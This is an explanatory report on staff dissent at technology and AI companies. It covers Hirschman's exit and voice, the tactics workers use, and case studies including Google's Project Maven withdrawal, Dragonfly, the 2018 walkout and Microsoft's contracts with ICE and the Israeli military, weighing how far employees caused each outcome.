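# When staff dissent changes AI company decisions, and why it lost force after 2018

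## What staff dissent is and what it tries to change

Staff dissent is when employees oppose a decision by their own company. They may do so internally, by asking a question at a staff meeting or petitioning the chief executive, or publicly, through a letter, a leak or a picket line. Staff dissent at technology companies drew wide attention in 2018, when thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, a contract to supply the US Department of Defense with image-recognition software for drones. Employees of companies including Amazon, Microsoft, Salesforce and OpenAI have since opposed sales to police forces, immigration agencies and armed services. Some employees of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, have also challenged how their employers handle safety.

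A campaign is an organised effort by several employees with a stated demand. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a campaign from the individual "actions" that make it up, so a petition, a tense staff meeting and a string of resignations over one contract count as several actions in one campaign. Success or failure is judged for the campaign as a whole, because outsiders can seldom tell which actions influenced management. Employees usually want to change a deployment decision, meaning the company's choice to release, sell, restrict or withdraw a technology, or to accept or refuse a customer.

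### Products and customers, or pay and conditions

Many protests at technology companies have nothing to do with deployment. *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025) used US newspapers to collect 153 worker actions at Google and Microsoft from the late 1980s to March 2025. Pay, benefits and employment status accounted for 28% of them, diversity and discrimination for 16%, and sexual harassment for 10%. Actions against war or in support of the Palestinians, which include most of the well-known objections to military customers, made up 14%. A rise in protest at Google is therefore weak evidence that opposition to Google's products has risen.

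Employees who ask for higher pay want a benefit for themselves, and management can work out what it would cost. Asking the company to drop a customer means asking it to give up revenue for the sake of other people, sometimes in another country. US labour law also protects joint action over working conditions much more clearly than it protects objections to a customer.

Some cases are hard to classify. In November 2026 Microsoft employees wrote in an open letter that "Enforced adoption of AI tools is making our morale, work, and products worse" (Kerr, *Joyless and demoralizing*, 2026). That is mostly a dispute about working conditions, because it concerns how the employees do their own jobs. The Amazon letter described in LeadDev's *Amazon employees demand a voice in AI decisions amid layoff fears* (2025) is harder to classify. More than 1,000 employees raised concerns about the company's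 AI development and asked for working groups that would give staff a say in how Amazon uses the technology. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 44 organisers in the United States and describes a movement whose members fight over both working conditions and unethical practices.

Collective action by staff is hardly dissent when management helps write the statement and then signs it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Fortune (2026). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's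 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The standard terms for this behaviour come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who dislike what an organisation is doing can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that makes them slower to leave and, in Hirschman's account, more willing to speak up.

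Exit is simple, but management may not learn why someone left. With voice, management hears the reason, but voice takes time, invites reprisal and normally needs many people to join in. Hirschman also thought that easy exit weakens voice. In his example, the parents who care most about quality move their children from a declining state school to private schools, and the state school loses its sharpest critics. An AI company could end up in the same position if its most worried researchers resign. But exit can also prompt voice. Hirschman revisited the question in 1993 after the collapse of East Germany, where mass emigration in 1989 had led people who wanted to stay to protest.

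An important difference between employees and customers in Hirschman's scheme is that employees have managers, who may see a critic as a troublemaker. A loyal employee may therefore keep quiet. Later writers on employment added a further option, neglect, in which an employee stays, says nothing and cares less.

Staff objections carry more weight when the staff might leave. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, describes bargaining power as the ability to harm the other side for failing to agree while withstanding the harm to oneself. For an AI researcher who is hard to replace, the obvious way to do this is to leave. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said in 2019 that "The best thing AI researchers can do is vote with their feet". In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared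 with 5% of technology workers generally. A quit threat helps a campaign only if management believes it.

### The tactics

An internal question is the mildest form of dissent. An employee asks on a message board or at a staff meeting why the company is making a sale, and an executive can reply without promising anything. In a petition, employees sign their names to a demand addressed to management. An open letter also addresses the demand to customers, journalists, legislators and possible recruits.

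Letters and petitions are the most common form of staff dissent. Boag and colleagues classified 150 actions on ethical issues up to 2021 from a public archive of technology workers' protests. Of these, 73 were letters or petitions and only 11 were protest strikes. An employee gives up little by signing compared with striking or quitting, so a long list of names is poor evidence of how many signers would leave, and executives know how little signing demands.

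Some employees go further and refuse to do the work, keeping their jobs but withdrawing from the project. In 2018 a group of Google engineers refused to build a security feature that the company needed for sensitive government contracts. There were only nine of them, but they had leverage because of their skills.

In a walkout, employees leave work together and return at a planned time. According to Belfield, about 20,000 Google employees and contractors joined the one-day walkout of November 2018. They were protesting sexual harassment and misconduct, so the walkout was a dispute over working conditions, although it shaped what employees elsewhere thought possible.

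Leaking is a form of voice that bypasses management. Anonymous leaks made up 22% of the actions in Abdalla's newspaper sample, the same share as quiet internal protest such as petitions and forum discussions, though a sample drawn from newspapers will tend to overrepresent leaks to the press. Leaks often come before other tactics because employees cannot oppose a project they have never heard of. Google's Dragonfly, a prototype search engine built to satisfy Chinese censorship, became public in August 2018 through a leaked memo, and a staff letter followed.

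Employees who resign publicly combine exit with voice. Jack Poulson, a senior scientist at Google, quit over Dragonfly and spoke of a "forfeiture of our values". Alex Hanna wrote a farewell letter to Google in February 2022 (reprinted in Tech Workers Coalition, 2022), more than a year after the company fired Hanna's manager, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. Resigning shows more conviction than signing a petition, but employees who have resigned can no longer threaten to leave or object in the next internal argument.

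Workers who form a union are trying to make their voice permanent. An employer must bargain with a recognized union over a defined group of workers. In the United States, recognition typically requires a majority in an election overseen by a federal board. Sum and colleagues contrast this with a minority union such as the Alphabet Workers Union at Google's parent company. Its members pay dues, but it cannot negotiate a collective agreement.

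Activists tend to think that more effective tactics are also riskier. Abdalla asked current and recently departed Google and Microsoft employees to compare 37 types of action. Actions that ranked higher for impact also tended to rank higher for risk, with a correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean identical order. Only five people completed the whole exercise, and it measured their beliefs about what works.

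### Who takes the decision

Several parties usually shape a contested sale. A sales or cloud division finds the customer and negotiates, executives approve the terms, and the board oversees the executives. A government customer also makes its own demands, such as the any-lawful-use term, which allows it to use an AI model for any purpose the law permits. That term became a central issue in the Pentagon contracts of 2026. A chief executive may therefore agree with a staff petition but still risk losing a customer by acting on it.

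Safety decisions can also involve oversight bodies. When OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026, they addressed their open letter to its Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that these bodies are responsible for overseeing safety at the company. The researchers could appeal to them but had no vote in them.

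In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors appoint the chief executive. German law reserves seats on the supervisory boards of large companies for employees; US and British law does not. The organisers of the Google walkout asked for an employee seat on the board. The Internet Health Report relays the view of Liz Fong-Jones, a former Google engineer, that management sidestepped the demand. In 2019, Amazon employees backed a shareholder resolution asking the board for a report on climate change, but Boag and colleagues record that 70% of the vote went against it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in November 2018 that he saw much good in giving employees a voice, but "There are decisions we make which they may not agree with" (Fortune, 2019).

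Belfield nevertheless treats employees as a possible "veto player" in military AI. The term comes from political science and means anyone whose agreement a change requires. On this view, management and the government thought that only the two of them had to agree, then discovered that employees did too. The idea fits when the work cannot go ahead without the people refusing to do it. It fits much less well when the company can reassign the work or a competitor will supply the same customer, and employees have no right to be asked in either case.

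### When a campaign has changed a decision

A campaign changed a decision if the decision moved towards the demand after the campaign began and if evidence links that move to the campaign, which is the hardest condition to meet.

In June 2018, 500 Amazon employees signed a letter calling on the company to stop selling face recognition technology to law enforcement. Amazon suspended police use for a year in June 2020 and made the ban indefinite in May 2021. Boag and colleagues present this as a successful worker campaign. The employees may well have helped, since Amazon moved towards what they wanted after they asked for it, but their share in the decision is unproven. In the two years between the letter and the suspension, Boag and colleagues also record academic research on the software's errors, pressure from civil rights organisations, and the mass protests that followed the police murder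 of George Floyd. IBM had announced its withdrawal from the business the day before Amazon acted.

The Google walkout is a better example. The organisers demanded an end to forced arbitration, the contract clause that sends employees' complaints to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and Google conceded that point within a week.

The best evidence that dissent changed a decision is a statement or internal record from the people who made it, naming staff objections as a reason. A concession that matches the demand and follows within days is also good evidence if nothing else had changed. Participants' accounts deserve more caution. Organisers want credit because it helps them recruit, while executives have reason to deny that pressure worked because admitting it encourages more petitions. The test will also miss some influence, because a manager who drops an idea that staff would hate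 leaves no campaign to study.

Outcomes also differ in size. In a full reversal, the company abandons the contested decision. A partial change meets some of the demand, as when Google ended forced arbitration for full-time employees but not for temporary staff and contractors. A delay postpones the decision. Amazon, for example, at first promised only a one-year moratorium. In a symbolic concession, the company keeps its decision but offers a meeting, a committee or sympathetic words. Microsoft, for example, replied to its critics in 2019 that it provides "many avenues for all voices to be heard".

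Public promises can be hard to classify. In December 2016, 2,843 technology workers pledged not to help build a registry of Muslims in the United States. Companies including Facebook, Apple and Microsoft then made similar commitments, plausibly because of the pledge. But the Trump administration never pursued the registry, so no company had to turn down a contract.

### Main campaigns, 2018 to 2026

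- April 2018: Thousands of Google employees sign a letter against Project Maven.
- June 2018: Microsoft and Salesforce employees petition against contracts with immigration agencies, and Amazon employees against selling face recognition to police, a spread described in The Christian Science Monitor's *In tech worker dissent, signs of a broader shift*.
- August 2018: Google employees circulate a letter against Dragonfly.
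- November 2018: Google employees and contractors walk out over sexual harassment.
- April 2019: Amazon employees back a shareholder resolution on climate change.
- January 2021: The Alphabet Workers Union announces itself.
- October 2021: Google and Amazon workers publish an anonymous letter against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government.
- February 2022: Alex Hanna resigns publicly from Google.
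- 2024: Google employees hold sit-ins against Project Nimbus.
- 2024: Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind ask for protection when they warn of AI risks, as reported in South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.
- November 2025: Amazon employees sign the letter on AI development and its use at work.
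- February 2026: More than 200 Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic's limits on military use, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026).
- 2026, month uncertain: More than 560 Google employees ask Alphabet to keep its AI out of covert military campaigns, according to Index.vn, a weak source.
- 2026: Google DeepMind employees campaign for union recognition.
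- July 2026: Employees of several frontier AI companies sign *Pacing the Frontier*, addressed to the US government.
- October 2026: OpenAI employees make the company's president back down, according to Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*.
- October 2026: Three safety researchers fired by OpenAI publish their open letter, and the company responds with a memo and a public statement, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.
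- October 2026: Google DeepMind employees resign over military AI, in a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).
- November 2026: Google DeepMind researchers ask for the removal of contract clauses that could silence warnings about AI, as reported in International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026).
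- November 2026: Microsoft employees publish their letter against enforced use of AI tools.

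## Campaigns that changed a company's decision

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in June 2018 remains the best-known success of staff dissent in the technology industry. It is also unusually well documented, because employees leaked much of the argument as it happened. Google made three more concessions over the following year, on a censored search engine for China, its handling of sexual harassment and an AI ethics council. In September 2025, Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit. Staff had pressed for change in each case, but the strength of the evidence that they caused it varies considerably.

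### Project Maven: the contract and the letter

The US Department of Defense launched Project Maven in 2017 to help it get through the video its drones collected. The software used machine learning to label buildings and other objects in the footage so that Air Force analysts could identify targets (The Intercept, 2019). By May 2018, Maven's algorithms were helping to pick out potential Islamic State targets, according to *Pentagon Will Expand AI Project Prompting Protests at Google* (Simonite, 2018). Google maintained that its own work was "non-offensive" and that the software only flagged images for a person to review.

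Google joined the project in September 2017 as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, on terms that prevented either side from issuing a press release without the other's consent. A few employees knew about the deal from the start and objected. One of the organisers, using the pseudonym Kim, later told Ben Tarnoff, a co-founder of Logic magazine, that the objectors first raised their concerns through official channels and with Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud. Human resources and the ethics compliance team dismissed those concerns. In late February 2018, the objectors described the project in a post on Google's internal social network, which was how most of the company first heard of it. The story reached the press within days.

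Early that year, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates one customer's computers from the rest of a network. Urs Hölzle, the company's top technical executive, agreed to postpone the feature, according to one source in Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018). Another source said only that the engineers got its scope reduced. Employees told Bloomberg that the refusal helped set off the Maven protests. Google could easily have found others to build the feature, so the refusal may have mattered more for its influence on colleagues than for the lost work.

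The letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, demanded that Google cancel Maven and that it adopt and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About 100 people signed on the first night and 1,000 within the next day. At a staff meeting that day, a woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid military work asked what voice employees had besides the question-and-answer session. Google co-founder Sergey Brin answered that being allowed to ask the question was the voice she had. Kim recalled that another 500 or 600 people signed that day, and a thousand more the day after.

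*Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) made the letter public in April, when it had more than 3,100 signatures, including those of dozens of senior engineers. A Google spokesman objected that most people had signed before the company could explain itself, according to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. But the explanations don't seem to have helped much. Google held three long town halls on the subject, and the total still rose to nearly 5,000 (the figure in Kowitt, 2019, *Inside Google's Civil War*). The signers were still a small minority. Bloomberg put 4,000 signatures at roughly 5% of full-time staff.

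The campaign had no central command. One group made sure that someone asked about Maven at every weekly staff meeting, another kept a list of colleagues who had quit, and a third made memes, which executives began to use to gauge employees' mood. A few employees refused to interview job candidates. Outside Google, an activist group called the Tech Workers Coalition started a petition in April for people at other companies. In May, academics published a supporting letter, whose signers included Terry Winograd, the doctoral adviser of Google co-founder Larry Page. Kim thought the letter put particular pressure on Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist at Google Cloud and a professor at Stanford.

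Gizmodo (2018) reported that about a dozen employees were resigning over Maven by mid-May, in what it called the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. One said they could no longer recommend the company to others and so had no reason to stay. Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland whose work would have supported later stages of Maven, also quit. Tarnoff, introducing the interview with Kim, wrote of "dozens" of resignations, but Gizmodo's figure is probably more reliable because its reporters had talked to several of the people leaving. Google had some 80,000 people and could easily absorb the loss of a dozen, so the resignations mattered more as a sign that others might follow.

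### Nine million dollars or 250 million

Greene told a staff meeting that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) showed that in September 2017 Google's sales team had put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would receive $15 million over 18 months. The team also expected spending to reach $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept took that figure to be Google's expected revenue, although the email's wording could also describe the whole programme's budget.

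Maven was worth more to Google as a way to win other Pentagon work than as a contract in itself. The same emails described it as "directly related" to the Pentagon's coming cloud contract, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon was also speeding up Google's security certification, which one sales executive called "priceless". Management had told staff that Maven was a small, one-off project, but in April the trade publication Defense One reported that it was a pilot for further work with the military.

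Li had warned in the emails that the subject was "red meat to the media" and worried about the image of humane AI that Google Cloud had been building. A sales executive had predicted that Google's role would "eventually get out" and suggested announcing it first. Google kept quiet, and when the truth emerged, employees who might have accepted a military contract had reason to distrust the people defending it. Kim thought the exposure of these misstatements hurt management as much as anything the organisers did.

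Greene corrected the figure on 8 June, a week after giving up the contract. "I did not always have accurate information," she wrote to staff. She said she had held back an earlier correction because it would have leaked and started another round of press coverage.

### Why Google let the contract lapse

On 1 June 2018, Greene told the cloud division's weekly meeting that Google would not seek another Maven contract when the current one expired in March 2019. The organisers were astonished. Gizmodo had reported in mid-May that the petition and resignations seemed to have had little effect on management, and Kim said some people in the campaign were becoming discouraged.

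Three people who heard Greene speak described the meeting to Gizmodo. She said Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to the passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). Engadget's *Google reportedly won't renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) repeats the account without independently confirming it. The New York Times had its own source and wrote, in a report carried by Business Standard, that Google was "hoping to head off a rebellion by employees".

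This is close to the best kind of evidence, but it has two weaknesses. Greene's words reached the public second-hand, and "backlash" could refer to criticism from the press as well as from staff. The Intercept published the leaked emails on 31 May, one day before the announcement, and Google must have worried about more such stories. But the press coverage itself depended on the staff, because journalists were working from a staff letter, internal emails and interviews with employees, and would have had much less to report without the dissent.

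Pichai later played down the campaign. "We don't run the company by referendum," he said at a conference that autumn, adding that he had listened to the people actually working on AI. Those people were employees too, so his remark doesn't rule out staff influence. Greene also wrote that Google had worked closely with its leading AI researchers on the principles that followed. Belfield attributes the successes of this period partly to the scarcity of such researchers, which gave them bargaining power that most of the signers lacked. If Pichai's account is right, a few dozen researchers may have influenced the decision more than several thousand signers did. Either way, staff pressure looks like the main cause, since legislators and investors barely feature in any of these accounts.

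The organisers got only part of what they had asked for. They wanted Google to cancel the contract, but Google let it run for another nine months. In *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) wrote, "I would like to be unequivocal that Google Cloud honors its contracts."

### The AI Principles and the JEDI bid

Google published its AI Principles on 7 June 2018. According to Fortune (2018), Greene had promised them in April, when she told staff she was sorry Google had signed the Maven contract without such rules and said it would take on no similar work until it had them. The principles ruled out weapons designed primarily to injure people, as GeekWire reported, and surveillance that violates international norms. They also ruled out technology "likely to cause overall harm" (quoted in Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*),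 unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

The letter had asked for a ban on building warfare technology, but the principles were looser. Google could still sell the armed forces cybersecurity, office software, training and health care tools, and Google itself would judge whether a harmful product had enough benefits to justify it. Google removed the pledge on weapons in February 2025.

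JEDI was the first large contract that Google's AI Principles might have affected. Bloomberg (2018) noted that the Pentagon's objectives for the system included helping "warfighters" make decisions at "mission-speed", which made it hard to present as ordinary data storage. In October 2018, Google announced that it would not bid, saying that it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also gave other reasons. Fortune (2018) reported that Google disliked the Pentagon's plan to award the whole contract to one company, and Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers* reported that Google lacked the necessary security clearances.

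Google therefore had a good commercial reason to stay out, since it was likely to lose. Amazon and Microsoft already held the authorisations it lacked. Engadget's *How Google's scandals gave rise to the tech labor movement* reports that the Tech Workers Coalition credited "sustained pressure" from workers. Employees did play some part, since their campaign had produced the principles that Google cited, and the nine engineers had held up a feature that would have helped it qualify. But these are unlikely to have outweighed the poor odds. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021 and replaced it with a contract split among several suppliers, as Google had wanted. Google won a place on it in December 2022, with its principles still in force.

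### Who took over Maven

The Pentagon kept analysing drone video after Google left. Other companies were already working on Maven. A month after the news of Google's role broke, the Pentagon had given the project another $100 million. In March 2019, Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, told staff in an email obtained by The Intercept that another technology company would take over Google's AI work on the project. He did not name the company, but said it would run some of the work on Google's standard cloud computing service, an arrangement that Google's internal ethics review had approved.

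According to Engadget, the successor was Anduril, the defence company founded by Palmer Luckey. The article is unreliable on some other details of the contract, and several companies worked on Maven, so Anduril may have taken over only part of the work. Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments, later became the main supplier. In May 2024, the Pentagon awarded Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, the targeting and intelligence software that grew out of the project.

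This is an example of displacement, in which one company withdraws and others supply the same customer. Google also kept an indirect interest in the field. The Intercept (2019) reported that Gradient Ventures, Google's fund for AI start-ups, was backing a company that helped the US Army analyse battlefield drone data. Google employees complained anonymously that such investments got around the company's promise to vet military uses of AI.

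Google's departure still caused the Pentagon some trouble. The Center for Public Integrity, drawing on internal documents and interviews with officials, reported that the department was "reeling" from the loss and looking for ways to win over Silicon Valley. Google became wary of defence projects for some years, according to Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). The military may have got a worse or later system than Google would have supplied, though nobody has shown that it did.

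Kim responded to the argument that somebody else would build the technology anyway by saying that when workers at one company refuse, they encourage workers elsewhere to do the same. Employees of Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce did start campaigns within weeks. But Kim's argument holds only if those campaigns succeed and the companies willing to supply the technology also have dissenters, and a company founded to sell to the military is unlikely to have many.

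### Dragonfly

Dragonfly, Google's censored search engine for China, became public in August 2018, two months after the Maven decision. It would have blocked material on subjects such as human rights and democracy and, according to Engadget, tied searches to users' phone numbers so that the authorities could trace who searched for what. Google had closed its earlier Chinese search engine in 2010, and many employees were proud of that decision.

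More than 1,000 employees signed a letter that mainly objected to secrecy. The Los Angeles Times' *How the Google walkout transformed tech workers into activists* quotes the letter: "To make ethical choices, Googlers need to know what we're building." Some people had worked on parts of Dragonfly without knowing what the parts were for. Jack Poulson, a research scientist, resigned that summer and then wrote to a US Senate committee that was about to question Google's chief privacy officer. He told Kowitt that he was the sixth or seventh person to give Dragonfly as a reason for leaving. Employees were more divided than they had been over Maven, and some supported a return to China.

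By the end of 2018, Google had told everyone on Dragonfly, its China search project, that it was reassigning them. It later said that it had no plans to launch search in China and was not working on it. Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, had always described Dragonfly as an experiment and said that "nothing was imminent". If so, Google had not yet made a launch decision that the staff could reverse, though the project might have led to one.

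In October 2018, Vice President Mike Pence also publicly called on Google to end Dragonfly, and members of Congress questioned Pichai about it in December. Google would also have needed the Chinese government's permission to launch. Press reports that December gave a more immediate cause. Google's privacy team objected after learning that Dragonfly's engineers had been studying search queries from a Chinese website the company owned. The engineers lost access to the data and with it their main means of improving the prototype.

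The privacy reviewers were also employees, but unlike the people who signed the letter, they could obstruct the project as part of their jobs. Dissenting staff contributed most by making the project public, because legislators could not object to it until they knew about it. The letter was one of several pressures, and probably a weaker one than the privacy team's objection. Belfield quotes the two employees who circulated it, who complained that organising against each new project was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

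### The walkout and forced arbitration

The Google walkout of 1 November 2018 was a response to a New York Times article published a week earlier. The article reported that Google had given Andy Rubin, a former executive, a $90 million exit package even though the company considered an accusation of sexual misconduct against him credible. Rubin disputed the report. Claire Stapleton, who worked at YouTube, suggested on an internal mailing list that its members do something, and within days she and others had drafted their demands in a shared document. The protest started in Tokyo at 11:10 a.m. and spread west across time zones. In total, 20,000 people in 50 cities took part.

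They wanted Google to end forced arbitration, publish a report on sexual harassment, let employees bring a colleague to meetings with human resources, and put an employee representative on the board. Pichai expressed support for the protest beforehand, and Ruth Porat, the chief financial officer, joined it. Some organisers resented this and asked why Porat did not use her position to meet the demands.

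Google conceded on forced arbitration in two steps. Within a week of the walkout, it made arbitration optional in cases of sexual misconduct. Two employees, Tanuja Gupta and Vicki Tardif, thought this fell far short. They formed a single-issue group and began lobbying in Washington, with an association of plaintiffs' lawyers, for a law against forced arbitration. In February 2019, days before Gupta was due to appear with members of Congress to launch the bill, Google dropped forced arbitration for full-time employees in all disputes.

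The staff deserve most of the credit for both steps, but they had help. The New York Times uncovered the payout, and the #MeToo movement had made such stories dangerous for employers. Microsoft and Uber had already stopped forcing harassment claims into arbitration, so Google risked little with its first concession. Legislators had more influence on the second, which came just as the bill was about to embarrass the company. Shareholders of Google's parent company, Alphabet, added to the pressure by suing its directors over the Rubin payment in January 2019. In a settlement the following year, Alphabet promised to spend $310 million on diversity and inclusion over ten years.

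The Los Angeles Times found that most of the other demands remained unmet a year later and that several organisers had left the company, some of them alleging retaliation. Google did let employees take a companion to human resources meetings, but companions could not ask questions, and nobody could act as one more than twice a year.

The change on arbitration has lasted, and Congress made part of it law in 2022 by giving people with claims of sexual harassment or assault the right to refuse forced arbitration, whoever their employer is. None of the campaigns over customers or products has produced as lasting a change.

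### The AI ethics council

In late March 2019, Google announced an eight-member outside council to advise it on difficult questions under the AI Principles, such as facial recognition. Its members included Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. A group of employees published a letter demanding her removal because of her views on transgender people, other LGBTQ people and immigrants. Engadget counted 2,556 employees among the letter's supporters.

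Google dissolved the entire council in early April, less than two weeks after announcing it. The company said that the council "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment. It did not mention the letter, but the speed of the decision makes the connection hard to doubt. Google also faced some pressure from outside. Academics and campaigners had signed the employees' letter, and Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, had already turned down a seat on the council. Because the internal and outside pressure responded to the same appointment, it is difficult to say whether Google would have kept the council if only employees had objected.

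The employees had asked Google to remove one member, but Google dissolved the whole council and said it would find other ways of getting outside opinions. This did Google little harm, because the council would only have given advice, at four meetings planned for that year. It also left Google free to apply its AI Principles without a standing group of outsiders observing, a result the signers did not want.

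### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

Some Microsoft employees formed a group called No Azure for Apartheid to get the company to stop selling its Azure cloud service to the Israeli military. In October 2024, Hossam Nasr, a co-founder, organised a vigil on Microsoft's campus for Palestinians killed in Gaza, and Microsoft fired him the next day, according to In These Times' *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*. The group kept protesting without result. In May 2025, Microsoft said its reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

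On 6 August 2025, The Guardian and two Israeli-Palestinian news outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft ordered an outside review within days. Protesters camped at its headquarters that month, and seven of them, including two current employees, occupied the office of company president Brad Smith. On 25 September, Smith announced that Microsoft had cut off certain cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, because its terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

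Journalists deserve more credit here than in any of the Google cases. The staff group had campaigned for well over a year, but Microsoft acted seven weeks after the article. Smith said the review had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report and thanked the newspaper for it. A group of shareholders had also filed a resolution that summer to ask how Microsoft checks whether customers misuse its technology. Still, the reporting drew partly on leaked documents and people inside Microsoft, so employees helped produce the story as well as keep attention on it. The protests may have made it harder for Microsoft to wait for the story to fade, but Smith did not give them as a reason.

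The change was also narrow. The protesters had wanted Microsoft to end all its business with the Israeli military, but the company only disabled particular services for one unit and kept its other business. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings off Microsoft's servers soon after the August article and, according to intelligence sources, planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud.

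## Campaigns that companies refused

Before Microsoft cut off the Israeli unit, it had spent seven years turning down employees who asked it to drop government customers. Salesforce, GitHub, Google and Amazon had mostly refused such requests too. Managers kept the customers but often offered employees something else, such as a sympathetic memo, a donation or an ethics office.

### Microsoft and immigration enforcement

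In January 2018, Microsoft announced in a blog post that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports migrants, would use its Azure cloud service. Microsoft wrote that Azure could help ICE "accelerate facial recognition and identification". The post resurfaced in June, while the Trump administration was separating children from parents who had crossed the border illegally. More than 100 employees then signed a letter to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as Bach (2018) reported in *CEO Satya Nadella Says He’s Against Family Separation*. They wanted Microsoft to cancel the $19.4 million contract and adopt a policy against working with clients who violate international human rights law. They also asked it to be open about its other government contracts, according to the letter's text in Gizmodo's *Microsoft Employees Pressure Leadership to Cancel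 ICE Contract*.

Nadella answered the same day. He called family separation "abhorrent" but said Microsoft supported only the agency's email, calendars, messaging and document management. He gave no sign the work would stop, as Axios noted in *Under fire, Microsoft CEO calls child separation policy "abhorrent"* (2018). Jason Zander, who ran Azure, told staff that the project involved no AI or facial recognition. That was hard to reconcile with the blog post, although a sales announcement may well list features the customer never uses.

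The next day, after a national outcry, President Trump signed an order to stop most of the separations. This probably made the campaign less urgent, since its signers had written about children and families. Microsoft kept ICE as a customer. In February 2026, The Guardian, citing leaked documents, reported that ICE had more than tripled the data it stored on Azure in six months. Microsoft replied that it did not believe ICE was using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians (Singh, 2026). That month, members of No Azure for Apartheid, the group that had campaigned over Israel, picketed Microsoft's headquarters and demanded an end to the ICE contracts too, the podcast Working People (2026) reported.

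### Salesforce and GitHub

In June 2018, more than 650 employees of Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers and staff, asked chief executive Marc Benioff to reconsider a contract with US Customs and Border Protection. Benioff replied that the agency was not using Salesforce products to separate families, and he kept the contract. The company offered $250,000 to RAICES, a Texas charity that gives migrants legal help, but RAICES turned the money down because Salesforce would not cancel the contract. Salesforce also set up an office for the "ethical and humane use" of its technology, where employees could take later complaints. In October 2025, The New York Times reported that Salesforce had offered ICE its AI tools to help recruit officers.

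The dispute at GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary where programmers store and share code, involved much less money. ICE had renewed a software licence worth about $200,000. Nat Friedman, GitHub's chief executive, told staff in October 2019 that the revenue was immaterial to the company and promised $500,000 to charities that help immigrants. About 150 employees signed a letter asking GitHub to cancel anyway, and at least five resigned over the following weeks. Microsoft employees circulated their own letter in support (Bergen and Bass, 2019, *Microsoft Employees Call for an End to GitHub’s ICE Contract*), but GitHub did not cancel the licence.

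GitHub was willing to give away more than twice what the contract was worth, so the lost revenue cannot explain why it refused to drop the contract. Conceding was risky mostly because of the precedent it would set. If GitHub had dropped one agency because staff disliked its policies, employees could have asked it to drop others, and officials might have wondered whether its parent company, Microsoft, was a safe supplier. Microsoft was then competing for JEDI, the Pentagon's cloud contract, and won it later that month. Nobody has shown that JEDI affected Friedman's decision, but it would have been an awkward time to refuse a federal customer.

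### The HoloLens headset

In November 2018, the US Army gave Microsoft a contract worth about $480 million to develop a combat and training version of HoloLens, Microsoft's headset that lays digital images over the wearer's view of the world. *Microsoft Wins $480 Million Augmented Reality Army Contract Amid Employee Protests* (Fleishman, 2018) reports that Microsoft had to deliver 2,500 headsets within two years and that the Army might eventually buy more than 100,000.

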